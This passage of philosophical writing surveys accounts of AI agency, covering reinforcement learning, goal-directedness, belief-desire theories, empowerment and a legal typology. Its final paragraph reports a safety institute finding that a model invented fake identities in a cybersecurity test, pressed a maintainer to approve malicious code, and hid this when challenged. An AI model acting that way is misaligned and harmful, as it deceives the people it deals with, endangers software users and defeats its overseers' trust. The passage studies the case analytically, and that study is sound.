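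Patrick Butlin argued in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024) that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thought that those that also search ahead using a model of their environment can act for reasons. The behavioral definition of intention can't distinguish these systems from ones that don't search ahead, because a CoinRun agent might change its route either by searching ahead or by following habits flexible enough to produce the same change.

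Leonard Dung lists five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Everitt and colleagues cite him when they call goal-directedness a key property of agents, but they measure only that dimension and use their own definition of it. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros set a much higher standard, requiring that an agent maintain itself as a living thing does, and concluded that current language models are not agents.

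Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the technical definition that most openly adopts a philosophical theory of action. Following Davidson, they require an agent's actions to be based on beliefs and desires, to follow rationally from them, and to be caused by them, so that an observer can explain what the agent did. They then build agents with an explicit probability for each state of the world and an explicit preference for each observation, which lets an observer read off why an agent acted. As with the earlier belief-desire-intention programs, though, this doesn't help us find the beliefs and preferences of a trained neural network. Wilson and colleagues also don't say what makes causation by beliefs and desires the right kind, a problem Davidson could not solve.

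One paper measures agency in a simple maze by "empowerment", which is how much an agent's choice of action can influence what it expects to observe. If two actions reliably lead to different observations, empowerment is one bit, and if they lead to the same observation, it is zero. This measure is closer to List's requirement of alternatives than to Davidson's theory, because a robot with many options and no preferences among them could have high empowerment without any reason to do anything.

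Some philosophers now ask what kind of agent an AI system might be in law. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) classifies agents as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company is uncontroversially a collective, legal, non-human agent. The category of individual, legal, non-human agents is controversial, but an AI system might belong to it without being a moral agent, since legal agency depends less on inner motives than moral agency does.

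Fourie's main example is a report by the UK's AI Security Institute about Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. During a cybersecurity test, the model invented several fake identities, tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to approve malicious code, and disguised what it had done when someone challenged it. Fourie's typology isn't meant to determine whether the model intended to deceive anyone. Ward and colleagues' definition suggests that investigators could determine this by repeating the test with a maintainer who approves everything without question, and seeing whether the model still invents the identities.
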